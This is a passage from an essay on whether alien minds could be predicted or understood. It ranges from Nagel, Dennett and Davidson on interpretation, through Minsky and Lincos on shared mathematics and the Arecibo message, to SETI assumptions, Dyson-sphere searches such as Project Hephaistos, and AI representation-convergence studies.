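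The more interesting predictions are less certain because they need assumptions beyond natural selection, such as that there will be animals, that their food will be scattered so that they have to look for it, or that they will live in groups. Earth is the only place where we can check how often each assumption holds. Octopuses are a reason for caution, since most species live largely alone and are still clever. Kershenbaum could reply that octopuses haven't built a civilisation, but then the prediction is about technology and rests on a single example.

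### Would old civilisations be machines?

Darwinian predictions might not apply to the aliens we are most likely to detect. Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, argued in a 2003 paper that civilisations much older than ours would probably have replaced biological brains with artificial ones. He assumed that a culture which can improve its intelligence will do so, which he called the *intelligence principle*. The philosopher Susan Schneider added in *Alien Minds* (2015) that the change would come quickly. Humans began to develop AI within about a century of inventing radio, so a civilisation might become largely artificial only a few hundred years after sending its first signals.

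Their argument needs four premises:

1. There are other technological civilisations, and most of them are much older than ours.
2. At least some civilisations last long enough to build machines more intelligent than themselves.
3. They choose to build these machines, or can't prevent one another from doing so.
4. The machines outlast or outnumber their makers.

The first premise is plausible if there are many civilisations, because stars were forming in our galaxy billions of years before the Sun. But if Carter is right, there may be no other civilisations near enough to matter.

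The conclusion can hold even if the second premise is true of very few civilisations. If 99 out of every 100 die out after 1,000 years and the other one produces machines that last 10 million years, about 99% of the civilisations in existence at a random time would be machines, because the 99 exist for only 99,000 years in total. But if the machines also lasted only 1,000 years, the figure would be 1%. The conclusion therefore depends much more on how long machine civilisations last than on how many there are, and nobody has observed one.

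The third premise is the most likely to rest on anthropocentrism. Schneider's figure of a few hundred years comes from human history, and even on Earth the change to a mostly artificial civilisation hasn't happened. Under the intelligence principle, almost any culture would want to improve intelligence. This is close to Bostrom's claim about cognitive improvement and has the same exceptions, since a culture might find such improvement too risky or might value its own biology. Competition might force cautious groups to follow reckless ones, but only if rival groups exist and can't enforce an agreement.

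If the aliens are machines, whether Darwinian predictions hold depends on how the machines reproduce. Machines that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for materials would be subject to natural selection, and those that copy themselves fastest would become more common, whatever their designers wanted. But software can check its copies for mistakes, so a machine that wanted to keep its goals might prevent them from varying. Without that variation, natural selection couldn't change the goals.

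In that case, the machines' origin would still offer some clues. Schneider suggests that aliens might model their machines on their own brains, so the machines could inherit some evolved traits. To predict those traits, we would need to know something about the makers, and the clues would weaken each time the machines redesigned themselves. After enough redesigns, we might have only convergent instrumental goals to reason from.

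## Whether a very different mind could be understood

If astronomers picked up a message from machines that had redesigned themselves many times, they would know little about the machines' history. Whether they could understand the machines would depend partly on whether they wanted to know what it is like to be one, predict what the machines will do, or translate what they say. People can do one of these without the others. A dog's owner can predict when it will bark without knowing what the street smells like to it. An interpreter at a chess tournament can translate everything a grandmaster says without knowing what her next move will be.

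### What it is like to be a bat

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, considers a creature conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. He chose bats because they are mammals and surely have experiences, yet most of them perceive the world mainly by sonar, judging the distance and shape of objects from the echoes of their shrieks. None of our senses works this way, so we have no reason to think that sonar feels like seeing or hearing.

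Nagel says that imagining yourself with webbed arms, catching insects in your mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day would tell you only what it would be like for *you* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. He accepts that we can have a rough idea of the bat's experience. A blind person who finds objects by clicking may be able to imagine sonar better than most of us, and we can all suppose that bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger. But Nagel expects that we could not describe some conscious life on other planets even in such general terms.

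Nagel argues that our failure to understand a very different mind would not show that it has no definite experiences. He imagines Martians studying us who might be unable to form the concepts needed to describe human experience. If they decided that we had no definite experiences, they would be wrong, and we know this because we have them. Nagel concludes that there are facts no human language can express, and that we may never be able to grasp some of them, however long our species lasts.

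This conclusion depends on what we are missing. The philosopher Laurence BonJour distinguishes two suggestions. We may lack the right concepts for a bat's experiences, or we may lack something other than knowledge of facts. Someone who has never tasted coffee has missed an experience, but philosophers disagree about whether they have also missed a fact.

We can understand a thing without sharing another creature's experience of it. Nagel thinks that a Martian scientist with no sense of sight could understand lightning as a physical event, though not how it looks to us. Intelligent bats might even learn more about the human brain than we ever will.

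### Predicting by ascribing beliefs and desires

Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a way to predict a system without knowing what its experience is like. We treat the system as rational and work out what it ought to believe, given its senses and situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs. We then predict, as we do with a chess program, that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

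In a 1981 essay, Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating how the particles in people's bodies and surroundings would move. In his example, a woman learns on the telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires would need an enormous calculation to predict the same thing, and would be amazed that a person could predict it without one.

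We can bring in human assumptions when we decide what a system ought to believe and want. Zoologists can predict that a bat will turn towards a moth in the dark because they know from studying bats that bats can detect moths and eat them. We would have to guess what an alien can detect and what it wants, and if we assumed it had a sense it lacked, we would expect it to know things it could not detect.

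A prediction can also succeed for the wrong reason. People who believed that the horse Clever Hans could do addition predicted his taps well, until Pfungst tried sums whose answers nobody present knew. The intentional stance therefore needs testing in unusual conditions, where rival explanations predict different behaviour. The same problem arises in disputes about whether language models have beliefs.

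### Davidson's argument about translation

If we could translate what aliens said, we could ask them what they wanted instead of guessing. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) asks whether a language could be so different from ours that we could translate none of it. A conceptual scheme is a way of organising experience into categories, and Davidson assumes that people whose languages can be translated into each other share one. Aliens with a wholly different scheme would therefore have a language that nobody could translate into ours.

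A quick reply is that if we can't interpret an activity at all, we have no evidence that it is speech. Davidson agrees with this conclusion but thinks it needs an argument. His argument starts from the idea that a scheme counts as a scheme because it fits the evidence. He says that a theory's fitting all possible evidence is the same as its being true. So a scheme wholly different from ours would have to be largely true but untranslatable.

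Davidson doubts that we understand this description. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to state when each of its sentences is true. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement translates the German sentence. Davidson concludes that we have no idea what truth in a language would be apart from translation.

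Davidson questions whether we could reach an untranslatable language through a chain of translations. Suppose we could translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnians.

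He then considers languages that we could translate only in part. To know what speakers mean, we need to know what they believe, and we usually find out what they believe from what they say. Suppose your friend sees a ketch, a sailing boat with two masts, and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." A yawl is a similar boat with its rear mast in a different place. Your friend may have mistaken one boat for the other, or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more plausible that they use the word differently.

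We would have this problem with every word of an alien language at once. If an alien makes a certain sound on 20 occasions, and it is raining on 19 of them, the sound might mean "it is raining", in which case the alien was wrong once, or "it is dry", in which case it was wrong 19 times. The sounds alone don't rule out the second translation. We reject it because we assume that the alien is usually right about the weather.

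Davidson calls this assumption *charity*. He thinks we have to make it, because we can't identify any of the speakers' beliefs as mistakes until we have matched their sentences with ours. Charity still leaves room for disagreement, but only against a background of agreement.

Donald Davidson claims that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts or beliefs radically different from ours. He doesn't conclude that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, because he thinks that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either.

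### Is charity anthropomorphism?

The principle of charity looks like anthropomorphism because it has us ascribe our beliefs to aliens before we have evidence that they hold them. Davidson defends it by arguing that we could have no evidence about what they believe until we had made some such assumption.

This defence works well for beliefs about surroundings that we share with the aliens. In the rain example, charity connects the sound with the weather, which is not specific to humans. We also have a separate reason to be charitable about such beliefs, because an evolved creature that was usually wrong about food and obstacles would not survive for long. But we cannot infer what aliens value from either point. A translator who filled the gaps in a message with love, pride or revenge would be anthropomorphising, even if the rest of the translation was sound.

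Charity also makes our own opinions the standard of what is true, so we may misread aliens who know more than we do. In the 18th century the chemist Joseph Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", because he believed burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If he had interpreted a modern chemist charitably, he could have worked out which gas "oxygen" referred to, but he might also have taken the chemist to believe in phlogiston.

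Davidson's argument is about speakers, so it doesn't make charity a condition of having a mind. Bats, for example, have experiences but no language for us to translate. Still, we need some likeness to ourselves before we have a reason to call something a mind. Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, argues that swirling patterns on another planet could carry out computations as sophisticated as anything on Earth, and that we should therefore call them intelligent. The AI pioneer Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, considers a similar suggestion about storms and streams. He replies that it makes no sense to call them intelligent unless we can say how their intelligence resembles ours. This is a reasonable rule for using the word, but it can't settle which minds exist.

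Nagel made this point against Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could talk about many things but could never understand others, such as the theory of relativity. A philosopher among them would be wrong to argue that nothing could be true unless they could express it. We might be in the same position relative to more intelligent beings.

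The example of the nine-year-olds is good evidence that our concepts may not cover everything. But translation wouldn't fail completely, because the children would understand adults talking about dinner or the weather. Davidson could say that this shared talk lets us make sense of the part they miss. Whether a completely untranslatable language could exist is still disputed. Even if one could, Davidson would be right that we'd have trouble recognising it. Archaeologists are confident that Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete, is writing because of its likeness to other human scripts and what they know about people. They couldn't rely on either to recognise an alien script.

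### Would aliens share our mathematics and science?

If we can only interpret minds that share many of our beliefs, it would help to know which beliefs to try first. Science fiction usually relies on mathematics and physics. Planetary Radio (2025) cites *Contact*, in which scientists decode a message of prime numbers. Djorgovski suggests that mathematics, physics, chemistry and information theory may be the only universal subjects.

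Minsky argues that all problem-solvers have limited time, space and materials, and that these limits force them to develop similar ideas. For example, a memory that stored only whole scenes would be useless because the same scene would hardly ever occur twice. If 50 features can each be present or absent, there are 2^50 possible scenes, or about a quadrillion. A mind that divides scenes into objects can recognise the same object in different scenes, and so learn from experience. For reasons like this, Minsky expects aliens to have ideas of objects, causes and goals.

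Minsky adds a *sparseness principle*, which holds that some useful ideas have no close alternatives of similar simplicity, so any mind that tries simple ideas first will find the same ones. He and his student Daniel Bobrow tested this by listing the simplest possible programs for a Turing machine, an idealised computer. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps forever. Every program that did anything interesting repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one, which Minsky regards as the beginning of counting.

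Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. Suppose we decide that 139 and 145 are the same number. Subtracting 139 from both makes 0 equal to 6, so 4 + 5 equals 3. A sum can then be smaller than either of the numbers added, which makes this arithmetic useless for keeping track of sheep. People do use arithmetic of this kind to tell the time, but alongside ordinary counting.

Minsky calls his own arguments very weak. The programs he tested were simple in one notation, but what counts as simple depends on the notation, as it does in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Adding one repeatedly is also much simpler than working with prime numbers. But the search is some evidence that counting is easy to find, and it didn't rely on assumptions about human brains or culture.

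The philosopher Rescher (2020), in *The Realm of Facts*, argues that sharing a universe with aliens doesn't mean we would share a science, because science arises from the interaction between nature and inquirers and so also depends on the inquirers' senses, needs and questions. He thinks aliens would have a science if they tried to explain, predict and control nature, whatever theories they ended up with. A society of porpoises might know a great deal about the flow of water and nothing about crystals, while mole-like creatures might never think of optics. Jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea with no solid objects might compare amounts without ever counting.

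Keaton (2017), in *Science is indeed special*, imagines microscopic aliens that can see single particles of light and feel single atoms, so they experience a world of sudden jumps. Counting comes naturally to them, but smooth curves are puzzling. *Xenology* says that scientists who began with geology instead of astronomy might have discovered the laws of heat before the laws of gravity.

Most of these examples concern where a science begins or what it emphasises, and don't show that we couldn't understand its results. People live on land and have no sense that detects radio waves, but they study the flow of water and build radio telescopes. The philosopher McGinn, in *Earth Philosophy*, also points out that the content of a science can depend on the planet where it develops even if its truth does not.

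Rescher's harder case is a science with different concepts. If aliens lived as overlapping parts of larger wholes, he suggests, they might describe all of nature in social terms that we would struggle to grasp. He thinks they might just manage to teach us their science from the beginning but could hardly explain it in our terms. He compares alien science to our own science in the distant future, which we can't predict now. That comparison supports a more hopeful view than his, because people in 1700 could not have predicted quantum theory, yet students with the same kind of brain learn it in a few years. Whether we could learn an alien science would depend on how much our brains limit us, which nobody knows.

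Minsky and Rescher disagree less than they seem to. Minsky expects sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variations, and accepts that very advanced aliens might have concerns we couldn't understand. Rescher's examples are most convincing for these later developments. The two conflict directly over the jellyfish, which Minsky would expect to discover counting if they became intelligent enough to solve hard problems. If they never learned to count, we might not hear from them by radio, since it is hard to see how anyone could build a transmitter without counting. But Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, considers whether aliens might develop technology without a theory of how it works, as people brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

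### Building a language from arithmetic

In 1960 the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language designed to teach itself to aliens by radio. Its lessons build on one another:

1. A number is a row of that many pulses.
2. A new signal appears between pairs of numbers, as in 5 > 3, 4 > 1 and 9 > 2. After enough examples, the receiver should infer that it means "is greater than". Signals for "equals" and "plus" follow in the same way.
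3. Short codes replace the rows of pulses, and the receiver learns symbols for unknown numbers and for logical words such as "and" and "not".
4. Signals of different lengths come with numbers that state how long they last, which teaches a unit of time.
5. Imaginary speakers set one another problems and call the answers good or bad.
6. Later lessons deal with space, motion and mass.

The fifth step introduces social ideas. If one speaker asks what 2 + 3 is and another answers "2 + 3", the first speaker calls the answer bad because it is true but unhelpful. The receiver can learn from this that "bad" doesn't mean "false".

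No number of examples can rule out every unintended interpretation. The signal in the second step might mean "is greater than" only for numbers below a million. Minsky answers that both sides will tend to find the simplest rule that fits, and he suspects that this would work even for Freudenthal's social lessons. It is more plausible for arithmetic than for the social lessons, because to follow the dialogues a receiver has to realise that there are two speakers and that one is judging the other. Rescher's aliens with overlapping parts might not divide themselves into speakers. Minsky also warns that we are bad at telling which of our ideas are simple. For example, standing on two feet feels easy to us but takes very complex machinery in the brain.

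### The Arecibo message

People can mistake a local convention for a universal one. Djorgovski recounts that Guglielmo Marconi, one of the inventors of radio, thought he had detected Martians sending the letter M in Morse code. Two dashes mean M only to someone who knows Morse code, which humans devised for their own alphabet.

Sending a picture still relies on an assumption about the recipient's senses. After a conference in 1961, the engineer Bernard Oliver composed an imaginary message of 1,271 binary digits, which form a picture when arranged in a grid of 31 by 41. The cryptologist Lambros Callimahos, who describes the message, says we may assume that all higher forms of life have sight or something equivalent.

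In November 1974, Frank Drake and his colleagues sent a message from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico towards a cluster of stars about 25,000 light years away. It had 1,679 digits, which is the product of two primes, 23 and 73. The digits form a picture when arranged in 73 rows of 23, but a jumble when arranged in 23 rows of 73. The picture includes the numbers from one to ten, the atomic numbers of five chemical elements, the shape of DNA, a human figure and the telescope.

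In five rows of three, the 1s in the 15-digit message 010010111010010 form a cross, but in three rows of five they form no recognizable picture.

```
0 1 0        0 1 0 0 1
0 1 0        0 1 1 1 0
1 1 1        1 0 0 1 0
0 1 0
0 1 0
```

Even a receiver listening on the right frequency would have to count the message's 1,679 digits exactly. If one were lost, the remaining 1,678 could only form a rectangle of 2 × 839 or 839 × 2, and neither would show the picture. If noise added one, there would be far too many possible rectangles, because 1,680 has 40 factors. Drake's team sent the message only once, so the receiver couldn't check the count against a repeat.

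A receiver without sight might still find the right arrangement mathematically. In a picture, a digit usually matches the one directly below it, so the receiver could look for the spacing at which digits match most often. But recognising a few of those digits as the outline of a body depends on a human way of drawing. The sender can supply some conventions in the signal. The message gives the height of the human figure as 14 units, where the unit is the signal's wavelength of about 12.6 centimetres, so the person is about 176 centimetres tall. The receiver still has to guess that the number is a height and that the wavelength is the unit.

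Communication could fail even earlier. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, imagine aliens who see no sign of intelligence in our numbers, equations or buildings. This thought experiment is about what is possible and gives no reason to think that such aliens are common. The scenario is also less plausible for aliens with radio telescopes, who must have learned to tell artificial signals from natural ones, if only to ignore interference from their own transmitters.

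### Do different AI systems represent the world alike?

Researchers can't yet compare our ideas with an alien's, but they can compare AI systems built in different ways. A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, and things the network treats as similar get similar lists. To compare two networks, researchers can check whether things with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other.

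*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their representations become more alike, because they are all learning about the same world. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows that real things cast on a cave wall. Pictures and sentences would be different shadows of one reality. Huh and colleagues gave vision networks about 1,000 pictures and gave language models the captions, then compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two systems. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Perfect agreement would score 1, and chance alone would produce about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether this agreement is strong or weak.

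In 2025, Jha, Zhang and colleagues ran a test that resembled translating a language without a dictionary. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, they trained a program to convert one text model's representations into another's without ever showing it the same text in both, so it had to rely on the overall pattern of each set. For the best pairs of models, its conversions had a similarity of up to 0.92 to the true representations, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. It could also match more than 8,000 shuffled texts to their counterparts without a mistake.

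Two studies from 2026 are less favourable to the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that some measures give larger networks higher scores by chance. After correcting for this, they found that most of the apparent agreement about the overall arrangement disappeared, but networks still agreed to some extent about which items were neighbours. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language fell substantially when they compared millions of items instead of about 1,000. The nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog may just be the other dogs in a small collection, but in a huge one they might be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, so the two systems have to agree about much finer details.

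Even strong agreement would be weak evidence about aliens, because all these systems learned from human data. People wrote the sentences, chose what to photograph and decided what to mention in the captions. Engineers also built the networks from similar parts and kept the designs that did well on tasks people care about. Suppose, for illustration, agreement has a probability of 0.9 if the world leads every learner to similar ideas, and 0.8 if it doesn't but the learners share human data. Finding agreement gives a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which hardly changes the odds. The factor will be close to 1 whenever shared data would produce agreement anyway.

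AI models of molecules and materials come somewhat closer to a fair test, because they learn from the arrangement of atoms instead of human writing. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared nearly 60 of them and found that they represented many chemical systems similarly. But people chose which substances to include, and much of the data came from simulations based on human physics. If Rescher is right, an alien's data would differ from ours in both respects.

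## What searches for extraterrestrial intelligence assume about aliens

Someone has to find an alien before anyone can compare its ideas with ours. To search for one, astronomers have to choose where to point a telescope and what would count as a discovery, and both choices depend on guesses about what aliens do.

### The argument for the hydrogen line

In *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, a short paper in *Nature*, Cocconi and Morrison (1959) advised astronomers to listen near 1,420 megahertz, a frequency at which hydrogen atoms in space give off radio waves. Morrison later recalled in the magazine *Cosmic Search* that neither of them had known the rudiments of radio astronomy, and that they settled on radio after a few weeks of reading. Their argument combines premises about nature, technology and what aliens want.

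| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| Some stars like the Sun have planets on which life begins. | Physical |
| Some of that life develops science, and some scientific societies last far longer than human history. | Technological and psychological |
| Such a society expects another to appear near the Sun and wants to hear from it. | Psychological |
| It keeps a signal going for a very long time without an answer. | Technological and psychological |
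| It makes the signal easy for a beginner to find. | Psychological |
| Only electromagnetic waves are practical for sending a signal across the galaxy. | Physical |
| Between about 1 and 10,000 megahertz, the waves pass through atmospheres and don't need enormous power or very complicated equipment. | Physical and technological |
| Hydrogen gives off waves at 1,420 megahertz everywhere. | Physical |
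| Beginners in radio astronomy soon build sensitive receivers for that frequency. | Technological |
| The senders foresee this and transmit near it. | Psychological |

The physical premises still look sound, since astronomers now know that planets are common. But physics can only show which channel would work. The conclusion that someone is using it depends on the psychological premises, which describe senders a lot like scientists. These senders are curious about newcomers, think about what a beginner would find easy, and wait patiently for the newcomer to join what Cocconi and Morrison call the "community of intelligence".

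Cocconi and Morrison make an invalid step from what is possible to what exists. They say it would be unwarranted to deny that some societies might last for a very long time, and conclude that there are civilisations far ahead of ours near some star like the Sun. However, their case for searching doesn't depend on this step. They end by claiming only that signals are consistent with everything known, that astronomers could already detect them, and that the chance of success is zero if nobody searches. They suggest starting with seven Sun-like stars within 15 light years, and a search that small could be worth trying even if patient senders seem unlikely.

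### Focal points

The hydrogen line is an example of a *focal point*, a choice that two parties can make without communicating, because each expects the other to find it obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in 1960. He imagined people who must meet in New York without having agreed on a time or place. Noon at a famous landmark is a much better guess than a random street at a random hour. *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI* (Wright, 2020) reports that an American television programme tried this with teams in 2006, and that they found each other within hours, at the Empire State Building and in Times Square. Schelling himself gave the hydrogen line as an interstellar example.

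A focal point helps even if it is only slightly obvious. Suppose there are a billion channels, and the sender and the receiver can each use only one. If both choose at random, they have a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing the same channel. If each has a 10% chance of choosing the hydrogen line, they have a 1% chance of both choosing it, which makes a match ten million times as likely.

The teams in New York shared a city, a clock and films in which lovers meet at the Empire State Building. We can't be sure we share much with aliens, and Wright examines the most promising candidate for common ground, physics. Max Planck devised units based on constants such as the speed of light, which he believed would keep their meaning for extraterrestrial cultures. The frequency these units give is far too high to use, so Wright divides it repeatedly by about 137, a number that comes from the strength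 of electromagnetic forces. This produces a "comb" of frequencies, including one in orange light and one at about 26,158 megahertz.

Wright then lists choices that aliens might make differently. Physicists can write Planck's constant with or without a factor of 2π, and the two versions give different combs. The comb uses the electron's charge, but some quarks have a charge a third as large. An astronomer might find the frequencies that atoms emit more obvious than any calculated from constants. That astronomer might also multiply hydrogen's frequency by π, to about 4,462 megahertz, so that nobody would mistake the signal for a natural one. Wright concludes that no very strong argument favors his comb over earlier suggestions, but that adding it to the list can only help.

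The choice of frequency matters less now that receivers can monitor billions of channels at once, but a good guess is still useful. Random noise in billions of channels will sometimes look like a strong signal, so astronomers have to ignore all but the strongest signals. If they check only three channels, they can take much fainter signals seriously. Astronomers also have to guess when to look and in which direction, and *Exoplanets and SETI* (2017) applies Schelling's reasoning to those choices. That reasoning relies on both sides wanting to meet, as the two teams in New York did. A focal point can help astronomers decide where to look for willing senders, but it isn't evidence that any exist.

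### Waste heat

Dyson's proposal to look for the heat from structures around stars doesn't require aliens to want contact. The heat follows from physics, as his simplest case shows. Imagine a shell around the Sun, at the same distance as the Earth, that absorbs all the sunlight. The Sun gives off 3.83 × 10^26 watts, and the shell has an area of 2.81 × 10^23 square metres, so each square metre absorbs about 1,361 watts. If the shell radiated away less than this, it would get hotter until the two amounts matched. Heat radiated inwards only lands on another part of the shell, so all of it has to leave from the outside. An ideal radiator at temperature *T* gives off 5.67 × 10^−8 × *T*^4 watts per square metre, and therefore

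*T* = (1,361 / (5.67 × 10^−8))^(1/4) ≈ 394 K,

or about 120 °C. An object at this temperature glows most strongly at a wavelength of 2,898/394, or about 7.4 micrometres, which is in the infrared. The Sun itself is brightest at about 0.5 micrometres, in visible light. A shell four times as far away would be half as hot, at 197 K, and brightest at about 14.7 micrometres.

The calculation would be the same for friendly aliens, hostile ones or machines, whatever their reason for building the shell. But it assumes that they use an enormous amount of energy. Dyson expected this because he calculated that population and industry growing at 1% a year would increase a trillionfold in about 3,000 years, and he thought this pressure would drive an intelligent species to use most of its star's light. His argument extrapolates from a few centuries of human history, and a society might stop growing long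 before then. Bostrom's argument that resources serve most goals is another reason to expect large-scale energy use, but it has the exceptions described earlier, such as goals that an agent can achieve with few resources.

### Project Hephaistos

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, looked for partial Dyson spheres among about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years). They calculated how 220,745 combinations of star and sphere would look. The modeled spheres were between 100 and 700 K and absorbed at least a tenth of their star's light. They kept the real stars that closely matched one of these models, then removed those in dusty clouds, those with unreliable infrared readings and those that looked suspect in images. The seven stars left were all M dwarfs, which are small and cool. Astronomers had only seen that much dust around M dwarfs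 that also showed signs of youth.

The infrared readings came from the WISE satellite, whose images at its longest wavelength blur together objects less than about 12 arcseconds (1/300 of a degree) apart. A dusty galaxy far behind a star could therefore make the star look warm. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources near three of the seven candidates, called A, B and G, and suggested that the sources were galaxies of this kind. Sharper radio images in the same researchers' *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025) confirmed that the source near G was a background galaxy.

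The project meanwhile added three more candidates. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked the nine candidates other than G, partly by comparing each star's position with that of its apparent heat. It found significant contamination in B and C, suggestive evidence of it in A, and marginal evidence in E, F, H and J. Only D and I showed no obvious signs of it.

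The James Webb Space Telescope observed D and E in 2025. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the extra heat in both cases comes from a galaxy that appears about one arcsecond from the star. A Dyson sphere at the expected temperature would be less than about 0.01 arcseconds across, so the telescope could not have seen it as a separate object. Candidate I passed the archival check, but D did too, so passing does not rule out a galaxy as the source of the extra heat.

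Suazo and colleagues had considered contamination by background galaxies and expected very few cases. By chance, about 12 stars in a million should have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate only to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at its two longest wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them added its light. This is an observation selection effect, because contamination made a star more likely to enter the sample. The same rate gives about 60 cases among all 5 million stars. Zackrisson and colleagues consider that figure too high, since it includes galaxies that other checks would have caught, but they think faint, dusty galaxies could explain all the candidates.

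### What the null results exclude

The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) looked for civilisations that had spread through whole galaxies. Roger Griffith and colleagues used WISE to examine about 100,000 galaxies, and reported in 2015 that none was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Fifty gave off enough infrared that the share could be above 50%, but one of these was Arp 220, a galaxy full of dust and young stars. The survey therefore excludes civilisations that use nearly all the light of any of these galaxies, if their waste heat is at temperatures WISE can detect. The heat from a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light could be hard to tell from the heat of ordinary dust.

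Suazo and colleagues report that an earlier Project Hephaistos study covered more than 100 million individual stars and found that, in the most favourable case, at most about 1 in 100,000 could have a Dyson sphere. The limit is weaker for spheres that are farther away or absorb less of their star's light. It counts every star with enough extra infrared, whatever the cause, so the true number could be zero.

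Danny Price and colleagues at Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded programme, reported in 2020 on a radio search of 1,327 nearby stars between 1,100 and 3,450 megahertz. No candidate signals remained after they removed interference from Earth. Their more sensitive telescope, at Green Bank in West Virginia, would have detected a transmitter sending about 2 trillion watts equally in all directions, or a much weaker one aimed at us. The radar at Arecibo was about ten times as strong as this along its beam. The search therefore rules out narrowband signals of that strength sent towards us from these stars, at those frequencies, during the few minutes when a telescope was pointed at each star. It would probably have missed a transmitter that ran for only an hour a year, or one that used lasers.

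A null result is also weak evidence against a civilisation if few civilisations would produce the signal the search looks for. If only 1% would, finding nothing at a star multiplies the odds of a civilisation there by 0.99.

### Colonial history and ideas of progress

Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017), in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, argue that some of SETI's assumptions come from colonial history, partly through science fiction. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart assumed that alien civilisations would have colonised the galaxy, "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". His "we" includes the colonisers but not the people they colonised. If he had meant all humans, a better example might have been the first people to settle the Pacific islands, which were uninhabited.

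Wright and Oman-Reagan also reject the idea that all societies progress along a single path from primitive to advanced. Social scientists in the 19th century held this view and considered Europe the most advanced. Later social scientists abandoned it, but people still assume it when they claim that all advanced aliens destroy themselves or leave their bodies behind. Such claims also commit the *monocultural fallacy* of treating a whole species as one uniform civilisation whose members will always behave alike.

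Other anthropologists have made related criticisms. Kathryn Denning has objected to predicting alien societies from simplified accounts of how human civilisations develop. John Traphagan has questioned the belief that a technologically advanced society would also be morally advanced.

If only some human societies built overseas empires, and mostly within a few centuries, human history is weak evidence that any technological species would do the same. The idea could still be true of some aliens, even though it comes from colonial history.

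Long (2019), in *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI*, claims that a search for deliberate signals must assume that any alien species would share human aspirations such as enquiry or conquest. He suggests that aliens might prefer to hide, or might have no interest in us. His claim is too strong, because the search only needs some species to be willing to send signals. Long makes a better point when he says that researchers who find something strange tend to ask only whether it is natural or a message, and so may overlook accidental signals, such as emissions from industry or spacecraft engines.

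Djorgovski thinks it highly unlikely that aliens would want to announce themselves and would do so in a way we could understand, using the technology of mid-20th-century Earth. People have made such assumptions since radio began. Marconi, Nikola Tesla and Thomas Edison all thought they had picked up signals from Mars, at frequencies that we now know can't get through the Earth's upper atmosphere. Djorgovski recommends using machine learning to look for unusual objects in huge astronomical surveys, which should reduce human bias.

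Automating the search won't remove human bias completely. Project Hephaistos used a program to recognise dusty clouds, but the program learned from 960 images that people had sorted by eye. Even if a program finds an unusual object without human help, someone still needs an idea of what technology does before calling the object artificial.

Defenders of SETI can reply that a search has to assume something, because otherwise no observation could count for or against it. A doctor may test first for the disease that is easiest to detect, without believing the patient probably has it. Astronomers can likewise listen at 1,420 megahertz without believing most aliens use it. Wright and Oman-Reagan say SETI researchers understand that their working definition of intelligence leaves out many kinds. The criticism is most serious when someone treats a rule for choosing where to look as a discovery about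 aliens.

### A psychology of alien minds

Döbler and Carbon (2024), in *Inferring their minds and analysing our beliefs*, want psychologists to examine these assumptions in a field called *exopsychology*. It would study how people imagine extraterrestrials and develop hypotheses about how extraterrestrials might think. Döbler and Carbon identify three requirements for SETI to succeed:

- Life has to cope with the demands of its own body and its surroundings.
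- It has to be able to change its surroundings on a large scale, and the surroundings have to allow this. An intelligent sea creature that could never light a fire might fail here.
- Its behaviour has to leave traces that our instruments can detect and that we can recognise as someone's work.

Döbler and Carbon accept that we have to start from the human case. They consider it admissible anthropocentrism to ask what made a human behaviour possible and whether those conditions might hold elsewhere, though they note that a behaviour being possible does not make it probable. Arguing that aliens will do something just because we did is, in their terms, inadmissible. For example, some people explain space travel by a human desire to explore, but this desire varies a great deal between people, and behaviour that was useful on a planet's surface may not be useful in space.

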